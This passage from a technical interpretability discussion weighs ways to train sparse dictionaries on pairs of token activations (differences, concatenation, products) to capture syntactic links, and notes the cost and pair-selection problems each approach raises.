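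Training on pairs of words also requires a way to choose the pairs. A ten-word sentence has 45 pairs but only nine syntactic links, and a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs. If the pairs were random, most would have no direct link. Choosing linked pairs from a treebank avoids this, but the result then depends on the annotation scheme. Universal Dependencies would supply the useful pair, "crack" and "lid". A scheme that puts the link at the preposition would instead pair "with" and "lid", which is too early for a left-to-right model because it hasn't read "crack" when it reaches "with". Pairs could also be chosen by high attention weights. This would train the dictionary on comparisons that the model makes, although attention often doesn't follow syntax.

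The last obstacle is that the researcher computes the difference between the two vectors, and the model may never do so. A dictionary could learn a feature for "verb minus noun" that is active on nearly every verb and its object. But it would be just as active on a verb and an unrelated noun, because it would reflect a separate fact about each token. Clamping the feature doesn't easily settle whether the model computes the difference, because altering the first vector, the second, or both can change the difference by the same amount. These interventions could affect the model's output differently, and the pair feature gives no grounds for choosing one.

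### Concatenated and multiplied vectors

A dictionary could instead receive both vectors end to end. A feature's value would then be

$$f_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{e}'_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_j + b_k),$$

and a dictionary of differences is the special case where $\mathbf{e}'_k = -\mathbf{e}_k$. With a suitable threshold, such a feature can require something of both words, for example that the first is "crack" and the second is "lid". But the reconstruction error is just the sum of the errors for the two tokens, so a joint feature helps only when two things occur together often enough to save on the penalty. Training would favour common combinations, such as "of" and "the", over linked ones. Published results on this design also seem to be lacking.

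Some relations call for multiplication. Suppose a model gives each word an identifier of 1 or −1 and links two words when their identifiers match:

| Identifiers | Linked? | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| −1 and −1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and −1 | no | 2 | −1 |
| −1 and 1 | no | −2 | −1 |

The difference between linked tokens' identifiers is zero, so a dictionary trained on differences has nothing to reconstruct that would represent the link. A dictionary trained on concatenated tokens would need a separate feature for each matching value, which is unworkable if identifiers are effectively random. The product is 1 for every linked pair, so a single feature would be enough.

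A drawback is that multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another gives $4{,}096^2 \approx 16.8$ million numbers per pair of tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. Multiplying only the few active features of two tokens gives far fewer, and the query-key pair features described in the previous section already do this. Their weights come from the model's own attention heads, so they are also less likely to describe comparisons that the model never makes.
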